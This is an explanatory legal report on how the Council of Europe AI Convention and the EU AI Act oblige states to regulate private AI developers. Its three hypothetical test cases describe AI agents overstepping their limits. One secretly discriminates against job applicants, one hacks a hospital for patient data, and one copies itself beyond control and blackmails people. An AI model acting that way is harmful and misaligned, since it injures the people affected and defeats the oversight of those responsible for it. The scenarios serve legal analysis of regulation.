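# The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI and the state duty to regulate private AI actors

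## What are the Convention and the UN Guiding Principles, and whom do they bind?

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention") is the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. It aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, drew it up with the EU and eleven non-member states, and it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights are 31 non-binding principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, and they cover every industry.

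The Convention applies first to AI that public authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, and then to the risks that private companies create. The Guiding Principles deal only with business. Private companies build and sell most AI systems, so it matters what governments must do about those companies. It is less clear whether the duties of governments and companies extend to harm from an AI system that acts with little human direction.

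### Why the duties fall on states

A treaty binds the parties that consent to it. Governments wrote human rights treaties after the Second World War mainly to restrain state power, and the parties are states or, occasionally, an organisation of states such as the EU. A company cannot ratify the European Convention on Human Rights, the Council of Europe's main human rights treaty, and nobody can sue a company at the European Court of Human Rights.

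International human rights law affects companies through the duties a state owes to the people under its authority. The state must respect, protect and fulfil their human rights. The Explanatory Report, a commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) published alongside the Convention, repeats this formula. The report helps to interpret the treaty but is not authoritative. To respect a right, the state keeps its own officials from violating it. To fulfil a right, it builds the institutions people need to enjoy it, such as courts and schools. To protect a right, it takes reasonable steps against harm by others, including companies. Lawyers call this last obligation the duty to protect, and courts call it a positive obligation.

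Suppose an employer installs software that reads its employees' private messages and scores their loyalty. The employer has not broken a human rights treaty, because it is not a party to any. But if national law gives the employees no protection, or a regulator knows of the practice and does nothing, the state may have failed in its duty to protect their private lives. An employee who has tried the national courts without success could bring a case against the state in Strasbourg. The state meets its duty by passing and enforcing laws that bind the employer.

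A state breaches this duty only if it fails to do what it reasonably could, so harm by a company is not in itself a breach. The drafters describe the state's task as an obligation of result, but the result they mean is domestic law that meets the international standard, and states can choose how to achieve it.

Lawyers distinguish the duty to protect from attribution, the rules under which a company's act counts as the state's own. The UN's International Law Commission set out these rules in 2001. A private company's conduct is the state's conduct if, for example, the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority, as with a firm that runs a prison, or if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Licensing or regulating a company is not enough. The state itself may be violating protesters' rights if a police force instructs a contractor to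 track them with face recognition. When a supermarket chain uses the same software on shoppers for its own purposes, the state is responsible only if it failed to take reasonable steps to protect them.

The Convention makes a similar division but draws the line in a slightly different place. A party would have to apply the whole treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, which the drafters take to include companies under contract with a public authority. Under the rules of attribution, a contract alone would not usually make a company's act the state's own. For all other private actors, the party would have to "address risks and impacts" but would have some choice about how. Most commercial AI development falls in this second category, so the duty to protect matters far more for it than attribution does.

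### The UN Guiding Principles

The Guiding Principles address the same problem but cover companies as well as states. John Ruggie, a political scientist and special representative of the UN Secretary-General, developed them over six years of consultation. They have three parts, known as pillars. First, the state has a duty to protect people from abuse by businesses, through policy, regulation and courts. Second, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, whether or not the local government meets its own duty. They are expected to do this largely through human rights due diligence, the process by which a company identifies, prevents, tracks and reports its harmful effects. Third, people harmed by a business should have access to an effective remedy, from a court, another public body or a complaints procedure. The Principles create no new obligations in international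 law. They restate the state's duty to protect, which was already binding under human rights treaties. The corporate responsibility is a standard of expected conduct, legally binding only where a national statute or a contract makes it so.

### What a framework convention is

The Convention, by contrast, is a treaty and would bind the states that ratify it. As a framework convention, it sets aims and general principles and leaves the detail to later agreements or national law. The parties to the 1992 UN climate convention, for example, negotiated emissions targets only afterwards, in the Kyoto Protocol. The preamble to the AI Convention likewise provides that further instruments may supplement the treaty on specific issues (Council of Europe, 2024).

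Meanwhile national law has to supply the detail. The drafters explain in the Explanatory Report that they kept the principles at a high level of generality on purpose, so that states could apply them flexibly in changing conditions. Many of the articles oblige a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, which means that a state whose existing laws are good enough need not pass new ones. The measures can include binding legislation, but also administrative guidance and industry agreements. They are to vary with the severity and probability of the adverse impacts, that is, of effects that take away or reduce someone's ability to enjoy a right. (The Convention covers adverse impacts on democracy and the rule of law too.)

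General wording is defensible because detailed rules about a technology that changes every few months would soon be out of date, and because states with very different legal systems had to agree on the text. But a general duty is harder to enforce, since a government accused of breaking it can usually point to some step it has taken. The drafters also say they did not intend to create new human rights or human rights obligations. They meant the treaty to make existing obligations work in practice where AI is involved. The Convention's strength therefore depends heavily on how much existing human rights law requires and on how seriously each party takes implementing the treaty.

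The Convention took about four years to prepare. The Council of Europe's Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence completed a feasibility study in December 2020 and a paper on the possible elements of a treaty a year later. The Committee of Ministers, the Council's decision-making body, then instructed a successor committee to write a binding instrument that would contain general common principles and be "conducive to innovation". Seven of the non-member states that joined the negotiations were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China did not take part. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, and it was first signed in Vilnius that September.

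### Who has signed, and who has ratified

A state becomes a party to a treaty, and takes on its obligations, only when the state has ratified it and the treaty has entered into force. By signing, a state shows that it intends to join, and under general treaty law it should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime.

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories to the Convention: fifteen Council of Europe members, five other states and the EU (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

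| Date of signature | Council of Europe members | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September 2024 | Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, United Kingdom | EU, Israel, United States |
| November 2024 | Montenegro | – |
| 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Liechtenstein, Switzerland, Ukraine | Canada, Japan, Uruguay |
| 2026 | Albania, Armenia, North Macedonia | – |

As of early December 2026, the EU was the only signatory known to have ratified the Convention. It completed its ratification on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Members of the European Parliament had consented to ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

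The Convention has not yet entered into force. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, including at least three from member states. Once it has them, three months must pass, and it would then enter into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four signatories ratified before the end of December 2026, the earliest possible date would be 1 April 2027.

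Ratification can be slow. Switzerland's government decided in early 2025 to ratify the Convention, but according to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026), the public consultation on the legally binding measures will not begin until spring 2027.

In an update from August 2025, *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly reports that the treaty had passed the threshold for entry into force and would take effect on 1 November 2025, with the United Kingdom, France and Norway among those that had ratified it. The United Kingdom and Norway have signed but not ratified, and France has not signed. A Council of Europe leaflet is also a little generous in counting all G7 members as signatories, since France, Germany and Italy are covered only through the EU's signature. No EU member state is listed as a signatory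 in its own name, although under EU law, agreements the Union concludes bind its member states.

The Convention currently binds nobody, and any statement about what it "requires" describes what it would require of a party once in force. States that took no part in the negotiations, including China, can accede only after it enters into force, and only if all existing parties agree to invite them. The United States, home to several of the largest AI developers, has signed the Convention but would have no obligations concerning private companies under it unless it ratified.

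### What counts as an AI system

Article 2 of the Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, "for explicit or implicit objectives", works out from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The article adds that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment".

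The drafters took this wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, which had revised its own definition in November 2023. The OECD's 2019 version referred to "human-defined objectives". The revision dropped that phrase, which matters for more autonomous systems. If a system picks up a goal in training that no person wrote down, it still has an implicit objective and so meets the definition. The text sets no upper limit on autonomy, but it excludes simpler software that only executes rules written entirely by people. A party may make the definition more precise in national law but may not narrow it.

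The treaty's duties apply only to "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, which runs from design to retirement. The Council of Europe's Explanatory Report lists planning, data collection, development, testing, supply, deployment, operation and monitoring, and retirement as examples. The drafters wanted to cover all of these activities, whichever actor is involved. They are mostly things that people and organisations do. The activity and the actor are easy to identify when a person uses an AI system as a tool to do harm, but harder to identify when the system itself chose the harmful step.

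### Three test cases

The difficulty is greatest with highly autonomous AI systems, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own means, with little or no human approval of each step. Such systems can do harm in different settings, and the law may work well in one and badly in another, so this report uses three hypothetical cases to test it.

**The deployed agent** is an autonomous system that a company offers to customers. A retailer buys one and tells it to fill forty vacancies. The agent searches the web for the applicants, infers from social media posts which of them are pregnant or ill, and drops them from the shortlist without disclosing it. Neither the developer nor the retailer told it to do this. Both are private actors within a regulator's reach, but what each should have done beforehand is an open question.

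**The internal agent** is used only inside the company that developed it. Engineers at an AI laboratory leave one running overnight to improve the company's next model. To get realistic medical text, it exploits a weakness in a hospital's computer system and copies thousands of patient records. The laboratory has never sold or released the agent, so the patients have had no dealings with the company, and the regulator may not have known that the agent existed.

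A **system outside control** is one that people can no longer direct or stop. For example, an agent built to trade online copies itself to servers it rents under false names. Its developer shuts down the original, but the copies keep running and blackmail people with stolen private photographs to pay for the servers. The developer can be found and perhaps punished for what it did earlier, but no order to the developer will end the blackmail.

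## What must a state do about private AI companies under Article 3?

In each of the three test cases, a private company develops or uses AI for its own purposes. If the Convention were in force, Article 3(1) would determine what a government had to do about that company. AGORA's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), an online archive's copy of the treaty, reproduces the wording. Under subparagraph (a), each party "shall apply this Convention" to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Under subparagraph (b), it "shall address risks and impacts" from all other private actors. Most of the argument about how far the treaty covers the private sector is about the difference between "apply" and "address".

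### Public authorities and their contractors

Subparagraph (a) is mandatory for every party, and the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report defines public authorities broadly. The definition includes any public-law body, from a town council to a supranational organisation, and any private person who exercises official powers. Subparagraph (a) also covers contractors, so a city that pays a company to run software for allocating social housing would owe the same safeguards as if its own staff ran it.

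The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reads subparagraph (a) as following the general rules of attribution, so that a contractor's use of AI counts as the state's own. But Stoyanova concedes that the treaty, the Explanatory Report and the International Law Commission use different terms for the link between company and state, which leaves some ambiguity. Lawyers could disagree, for example, about a private clinic that treats publicly insured patients. Whether (a) or (b) applies depends on the activity, so one company can come under both. If a developer licenses the same model to a tax authority and to a bank, the tax authority's use comes under (a) and the bank's under (b).

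### What "address" demands

Article 3(1)(b) requires a party to address risks in a manner "conforming with the object and purpose" of the Convention. Paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report explains that this phrase brings in everything in Article 1. A party therefore has to adopt measures, or keep suitable ones in place, and cooperate with the other parties. Because "address" is a loose word, the drafters tried to prevent a government from meeting the obligation by merely acknowledging a risk, for example by appointing a committee to discuss it.

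In the same paragraph, however, the drafters loosen the duty considerably. A party need not pass new legislation and may rely on administrative or even voluntary measures. The drafters say the obligation is still binding and only the type of measure can vary.

A voluntary code would probably not be enough in every case, though, because measures have to match the severity and probability of harm. The drafters also expect each party to assess the risks in a given context, including imbalances of power, before deciding whether its existing rules are adequate. They list recruitment, credit scoring and targeted advertising among the uses that could affect a whole society. On this reading, a code of conduct might be enough for software that recommends films but not for software that screens job applicants, especially if employers ignore the code. A government that had never assessed the risks would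 have a weak case that it had complied, whatever measures it had taken. No treaty body has yet had the chance to confirm or reject this interpretation.

### The declaration

Each party must declare to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe how it intends to meet its duty under subparagraph (b). It can do this either when it signs or when it deposits its instrument of ratification, so a state that has signed without making a declaration has not broken any rule. The Secretary General passes each declaration on to the other parties.

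A party can meet the duty in two ways. It can apply Chapters II to VI of the Convention to private actors as well. These chapters contain the substantive obligations, which are to protect human rights and democratic processes, ensure oversight and accountability, provide remedies, and assess and reduce risks. Alternatively, the party can take "other appropriate measures", which the treaty does not define.

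This choice could matter a great deal to the pregnant applicants whom the retailer's hiring agent secretly drops. A government that had declared full application would need rules that require someone to document the use of such systems and that let rejected applicants get enough information to contest the decision. Article 14 sets out these requirements, with qualifications such as "where appropriate". A government that had chosen other measures could point to its existing discrimination law and some guidance for employers. If that law works well, the applicants may be no worse off. But they would first have to find out that the agent had dropped them, and nothing in Article 3(1)(b) specifically obliges the government to help them do so.

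Parties may amend their declarations at any time, and the treaty does not restrict the direction of the change. A government that started with full application could switch to other measures after an election by notifying the Secretary General. The drafters say in paragraph 30 of the Explanatory Report that they expect the approaches of parties that decline full application to develop as their regulation of the private sector evolves. This is only an expectation of more regulation, and the paragraph does not address a party that moves away from full application.

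The one fixed limit is that a party, in carrying out its duty under subparagraph (b), may not derogate from or limit its existing international obligations to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If the European Court of Human Rights requires effective legal protection against a certain kind of surveillance by employers, for example, a state bound by the Court's judgments could not rely on a voluntary code alone as its "appropriate measure". Articles 21 and 22 support the same conclusion, since they preserve existing rights and allow parties to give wider protection than the Convention does.

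The minimum a state must do depends on which treaties it has already joined. The European Convention on Human Rights does not bind the United States, Canada or Japan. All three have other human rights obligations, including under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but no regional human rights court can rule that they failed to protect someone from a company. The clause therefore gives the most protection to people in Council of Europe member states, who can already turn to the European Court of Human Rights, and less to people in the countries where many of the largest AI developers are based.

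### Why this is not formally an opt-out

A state that ratifies the Convention cannot opt out of its obligations on private companies under Article 3(1)(b). It can choose how to meet them, but it must take measures and publicly declare which method it is using. Within two years of joining, it must also report on what it has done under Article 3(1)(a) and (b). It cannot avoid these duties by entering a reservation, the usual way to exclude part of a treaty. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician who followed the talks for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, points out in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the only reservation the Convention permits concerns federal states.

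The negotiators also considered real opt-out clauses but adopted a different text. According to Ævarsdóttir, one of these clauses would have covered private companies by default. A state could have excluded them by declaration, but only under strict conditions, and it would still have had to take appropriate steps to address the risks. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted this clause as a fallback. It might have protected people better than the adopted text, because a government that did nothing would have been bound by the full treaty for both sectors, whereas the adopted text applies fully to companies only if a government chooses that.

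### From equal coverage to a choice

The first drafts gave states no such choice. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence, the government representatives who negotiated the treaty, made four drafts public, starting in June 2022. The second, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), covered the whole lifecycle of AI systems, whether the actors involved were public or private. It called those who develop a system AI providers, those who operate it AI users, and those whose rights it affects AI subjects. States would have had to ensure a right to human review of decisions that an AI system made or substantially informed. People would also have had a right to know that they were dealing with a machine and, where appropriate, the option of dealing with a human.

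Stoyanova describes these early drafts as regulating private actors directly. This is slightly overstated, because most of the duties in the January 2023 text begin with "Each Party shall" and would have applied to companies through national law. But states could not have decided whether the treaty's principles covered the private sector.

The next version, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023), omitted the phrase about public and private actors and the definitions of provider, user and subject. Stoyanova treats this draft as the turning point after which the treaty regulated companies only indirectly and no longer gave AI subjects concrete rights.

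The July wording is less clear-cut than that suggests. It applied the Convention to any AI system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Because it did not mention who was using the system, it excluded nobody. The Council of Europe's own committee on democracy and governance read it as setting a framework for regulating private-sector activities. As Stoyanova acknowledges, it also kept one individual right, the right to know that one is interacting with an AI system. That right was later dropped. The final Article 15 only requires a state to "seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people are notified, and it no longer includes the option of dealing with a human.

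By December 2023 the disagreement was visible on the page. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out rival versions of the article on scope:

- The Convention would apply to AI activities in general, with no distinction between public and private actors.
- It would apply to public authorities, and states would "take appropriate steps" to realise it in the private sector.
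- It would apply to everyone in principle, but for private entities states would only have to "address progressively" the risks and impacts, in accordance with the Convention's requirements.

The adopted treaty's language on companies most resembles the last of these. The negotiators made the duty stricter by dropping "progressively", which would have let states act gradually. They also made it much vaguer by replacing the reference to the Convention's requirements with one to conformity with its object and purpose.

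The drafting group settled the final wording at the very end of the talks in March 2024. Ævarsdóttir, who could attend the plenary meetings but not the drafting sessions, complains that the plenary had no time to debate it meaningfully. The official record, the Council of Europe's *10th Plenary Meeting* (2024), notes that the committee examined, discussed and approved the drafting group's revised draft, but does not record what any government said.

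### What is known about the American role

Several accounts identify the United States as the main opponent of equal coverage. Euractiv reported in *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (June 2023) that the US had been trying from the start to limit the treaty to public bodies, with support from the United Kingdom, Canada and Israel. A US proposal, which Euractiv had seen, would have applied the Convention to AI used by a state or on its behalf and let each party declare how much further it should extend. Companies' own use of AI would have been covered only if their government opted in. The article also reports that the US had requested and obtained drafting sessions open only to potential signatories, which excluded civil society and industry observers.

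The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reports that the talks were deadlocked by January 2024 and that the US, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK had threatened not to sign. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, was preparing to oppose the exemption for private companies. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the Commission was concerned about protecting human rights in the private sector. The US, Canada and Japan had no vote in the committee, but they had leverage because, as CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* observes, a treaty without their signatures would have had much less power and reach.

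Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, draws on interviews with people close to the negotiations to explain why American officials did not want to accept treaty obligations about companies. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, the Biden administration could act only within existing law, and officials did not want to get ahead of domestic policy. They did want democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, partly with China in mind, and they regarded public-sector use as the most feasible basis for agreement.

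Hoxtell's account also helps explain why the EU gave way. The EU's AI Act, a regulation that binds companies directly, was going through the legislature at the same time, and European officials knew that complying with it would satisfy their obligations under the Convention. A flexible treaty would therefore not weaken the rules inside the EU. Many member states, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred wide participation to an ambitious text that few countries outside Europe would join. So the Commission could oppose a complete exclusion of companies and still accept a compromise that let other countries do less.

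All of this rests on press leaks and interviews. Stoyanova asked the committee's secretariat for the preparatory documents and learned in April 2025 that these, including states' positions, are not public. Some governments' comments on the first draft appeared on the website of the campaign group Statewatch, but there is no public official record to check the reporting against. The accounts agree closely on what the US wanted, but they are much weaker evidence of who proposed which words in the final text.

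Such secrecy is normal at the Council of Europe. In 1965 the Parliamentary Assembly recommended publishing the preparatory work on the organisation's treaties. The Committee of Ministers refused, but agreed that explanatory reports could be published if they did not reveal the attitudes of national delegations. Lawyers may consult a treaty's drafting history when its words are unclear. For Article 3, they can read the successive drafts and the Explanatory Report, but they have no record of what the negotiating governments thought "other appropriate measures" meant.

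### The criticism

Much of the criticism came before the final compromise, when a treaty for public bodies alone was still possible. Around fifty organisations signed ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to Council of Europe AI Convention negotiators*, which warned against handing companies a "blank check" and called for equal coverage of the public and private sectors. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the independent privacy authority for the EU's own institutions, argued that a public-only treaty would contradict the Committee of Ministers' mandate for an instrument "of a transversal character", meaning one that cuts across sectors (EDPS, 2024). The negotiators did not adopt a public-only treaty, so these objections apply only in part to the final text.

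The compromise did not satisfy the critics either. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which represents bodies such as national human rights commissions, told the closing plenary that the different treatment of the private sector created "an important protection gap", and singled out the possibility of non-binding regulation. One of these bodies, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, was still asking its government for equal coverage of both sectors the day before the treaty's adoption, in its *Letter to DETE on AI Convention*. After adoption, ECNL's *Council of Europe AI Convention adopted* protested that the negotiators had ignored every call to avoid double standards for the two sectors.

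*The world's first treaty on AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital, an advocacy group that observed the negotiations, explains most clearly why letting states choose their method can look like an opt-out. "Other appropriate measures" could include non-binding codes or self-regulation. In principle, a government could endorse a code written by its own AI industry, declare this as its measure and report on it, all without changing national law. The group still considers the treaty's approach better than leaving the private sector out altogether.

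The Parliamentary Assembly, which brings together members of national parliaments and advises the Committee of Ministers, called the differentiated approach "a significant loophole" in an opinion it adopted unanimously. It had already concluded in 2020 that voluntary principles were not an adequate way to regulate AI. In the opinion, it said the approach made the treaty's obligations less predictable and went against the principle that states must protect people from abuses by private actors. Yet it did not propose amending Article 3(1)(b), because Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen negotiations on that point. Instead, it urged all Council of Europe members to declare that they would apply the treaty fully to private actors, and hoped that reporting and peer pressure would lead other parties to do the same over time.

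### The replies

Defenders of the compromise argue that it was needed to attract more parties. Ævarsdóttir accepts much of this argument. AI crosses borders, a treaty limited to Europe would leave out the main developers, and earlier Council of Europe conventions on cybercrime and data protection have gained parties well beyond the continent. All five governments that press reports named as supporters of a narrower scope have signed the Convention, and they might not have signed a stricter one. But none of the five is known to have ratified it, so the concession has not yet bound any of them to the Convention's terms.

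Campaigners answered the membership argument in an open letter to the US Secretary of State, which Ævarsdóttir quotes. They suggested that the United States take an exception to any provisions that conflicted with American law, rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards it was prepared to establish. The adopted text partly meets this point, because any government that wants full coverage can declare it. However, the critics did not get a common standard that applied to every state that did not opt out.

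Another argument for flexibility is that many private uses of AI already fall under discrimination, consumer or data protection law. A government that enforces these laws well may protect people better than one that copies the Convention's principles into a new statute and then neglects it. This is a fair reason to let states choose the legal instrument, but a weaker reason to let them decide which protections people should have.

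Stoyanova doubts that the two options differ much. Even a party that chose full application would mostly have to "adopt or maintain measures", and the Explanatory Report allows it to do this by administrative means. A party that chose other measures would still have to address the risks effectively enough to conform with the Convention's purpose. On Stoyanova's reading, both options give states positive obligations to regulate private actors, including obligations to prevent harm.

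The Assembly and Stoyanova both rely on positive obligations, but the Assembly thinks the compromise conflicts with them, while Stoyanova reads the compromise as including them. The bar on limiting existing obligations supports Stoyanova's legal reading, since a party cannot use its declaration to do less than human rights law already requires. The Assembly has a point about predictability, because few courts have yet said what human rights law requires governments to do about private AI.

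Stoyanova is also more convincing about the means available to a state than about what it has to achieve. Full application includes requirements for documentation, a way to complain to a competent authority, continuing assessment of risks and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Other parties could check what a government had done about each requirement. If a state chooses "other appropriate measures" instead, anyone who thinks it has done too little has no such list to rely on and must first show that human rights law, or the Convention's general purpose, demanded more. The applicants whom the hiring agent rejected could spend years litigating a point that Article 14 would have settled at the outset.

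## How have governments said they will meet that duty?

By late October 2026, three signatories had told the Council of Europe how they would address AI risks from private companies. Norway and the EU promised to apply the Convention's duties to these companies, the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The Dutch government's record of the treaty shows no declaration from the other 18 signatories, which can still make one when they ratify.

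### Norway, Ukraine and the EU

Norway made its one-sentence declaration on the day it signed the Convention, 5 September 2024. It undertook to apply Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors. It did not limit which activities or companies this covered, and it named no statute.

Ukraine signed on 15 May 2025. Its declaration promised measures consistent with the Convention's object and purpose, which the treaty already requires, but didn't name any. This probably satisfies Article 3, but it gives other governments no specific commitments to check. Ukraine's domestic policy is more informative. In an October 2023 roadmap, its Ministry of Digital Transformation proposed starting with voluntary codes and tools for companies and later passing a law modelled on the AI Act. Ukraine has applied to join the EU, and would have to apply the Act if it became a member. It could then amend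 its declaration, or keep it and report the Act as its "other measure".

The EU made its declaration when it ratified the Convention, not when it signed. It said it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and that other EU law "may also apply".

In practice, Norwegian companies may end up under nearly the same rules as companies in the EU. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends much EU law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and in 2025 its government consulted on a law to implement the AI Act. But Norway's promise does not depend on the Act, so if the Convention required a safeguard that the Act lacks, Norway would have to provide it through another law. The EU, by contrast, might argue that it had promised only what the Act requires.

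### A new ratification, and who can still ratify

Until October 2026, only the EU had ratified the Convention. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records that Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, and its November list shows no further ratifications. The Convention therefore needs three more to enter into force, at least two of them from Council of Europe members.

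Bosnia and Herzegovina had to choose its method by the day it deposited its instrument of ratification. The October list shows only that the country ratified, so its choice is not yet clear. According to the Council of Ministers' *Councill of Ministers of Bosnia and Herzegovina Holds Its 81 Session* (2025), the government expected that joining would oblige it to pass new laws and harmonise existing ones, which either method could involve.

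The EU's 27 member states are not expected to ratify the Convention individually. In *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which approved the EU's ratification, the Council of the European Union concluded that only the Union has the power to join, because the Convention overlaps so much with EU legislation. (This Council consists of ministers from the EU's member states and is separate from the Council of Europe.) All 27 states also belong to the Council of Europe, so the ratifications still needed from its members have to come from the other 19. Fifteen of those have signed, and one has now ratified.

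The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body in which the parties will supervise the treaty. If the other parties refuse, the ministers' fallback is for the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose that the member states join alongside the Union. But the parties will settle the voting rules only after the Convention enters into force, so the fallback cannot help the Convention reach the five ratifications it needs first.

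### What the EU's wording leaves out

The Council of the European Union decided that the EU will implement the Convention "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The other laws it lists include those on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and product safety. It therefore plans no new legislation for the treaty, reasoning that the Convention and the AI Act "coincide to a large extent".

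The EU's declaration is worded more narrowly than the Convention. It covers private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. Placing on the market means supplying a system there for the first time, and making available means any commercial supply. The declaration does not mention other stages of the AI lifecycle that the Convention covers, such as development and testing. It also omits "putting into service", a term the ministers used to describe the AI Act in the same decision. In EU law, that term includes a company's first use of a system it built for itself, though "using" probably covers most of these cases.

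The AI Act's duties usually begin with a sale, but they indirectly cover the development of products that reach customers, because a company cannot meet them without doing certain work during development. Before it sells a high-risk system, for example, it must assess the risks, examine its training data for bias and write technical documentation.

The gap is wider for systems that never reach the market. The declaration's wording may still cover the laboratory with the internal agent, because the laboratory was "using" the agent, but exemptions for research might exclude that case.

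The EU would have a weak case if it relied on its narrower wording to avoid responsibility for development, since a declaration cannot narrow the duty to address private-sector risks. If the EU has not promised to apply Chapters II to VI to private development, it must still address the risks by other appropriate measures, and it has declared none. The declaration reads more naturally as a promise to apply the chapters in full, using the AI Act to do so. The EU would then have to make up for any shortfall in the Act. It might reply that no party objected to its wording, but the treaty is not yet in force, so the lack of objections is weak evidence for the narrower reading.

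### Human oversight of high-risk systems

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its intended use, regardless of how independently it acts. The high-risk category covers uses in fields such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products like lifts and medical devices. The Act imposes few requirements on most other software.

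Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it safely. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, must give this job to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Under Article 26, the deployer must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

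The hiring agent would be a high-risk system if its developer had marketed it for recruitment. The applicants would then learn that the retailer was using AI, and a recruiter could stop the agent. But Article 14 does not require a person to approve each step. A recruiter who reviewed the shortlist would see forty plausible candidates and might never ask who was missing. The Act also requires automatic logs, which might help the rejected applicants more because an investigator could use them to reconstruct the agent's searches.

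A general-purpose agent makes this harder. Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, as shown in its instructions and advertising. If the developer sold the agent as an all-round office assistant and the retailer decided to recruit with it, Article 25 would treat the retailer as the provider and make it responsible for the developer's design. The developer would normally have to help the retailer with information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A developer can therefore pass much of the legal burden to its customers by excluding those uses in its terms of use, though a regulator might not accept the exclusion if the developer's salespeople were recommending the agent to recruiters.

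Article 14's human oversight duty would not apply to the other two test cases, the internal agent and the trading agent, however much freedom they had, because improving AI models and trading online are not on the list of high-risk uses.

### Systemic risk and loss of control

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. These rules come closest to regulating autonomy itself. The strictest of them apply to models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could cause serious harm at scale to public safety, fundamental rights or society. Under the Act, a model is presumed to be in this class if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

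Article 55 gives the provider of such a model four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission
- protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity

The second duty covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, so on this point the Act goes further than the wording of the EU's declaration. The Act's preamble, which helps to interpret the duties but creates none, also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models, and control problems that arise when a model does not follow human intent.

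The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Companies can sign it voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The chapter lists several possible sources of loss of control, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and the autonomous creation of other AI systems.

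A signatory must write a safety framework that defines levels of risk and states which it considers acceptable. It then works through scenarios, tests the model, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable with a margin for error. If not, it must add safeguards and may have to restrict the model, withdraw it or stop developing it. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market, and in many cases outside evaluators must also test the model. The security measures must also guard against theft or sabotage by the model itself.

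The code gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control, and fifteen days for certain serious harms to health, fundamental rights or property. If the laboratory in the internal-agent case had signed and its model came under the Act, it would probably have to tell the AI Office about the hospital within five days, but any duty to tell the patients would have to come from other law.

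These are the most specific rules on loss of control in any of the three declared approaches, but they have two important weaknesses. First, each company sets its own limit on acceptable risk, although the AI Office can challenge it. Second, the duties fall on the provider of the underlying model, so a small firm that bought access to that model and turned it into the trading agent would usually have none of them, even if its own design choices had made the escape possible.

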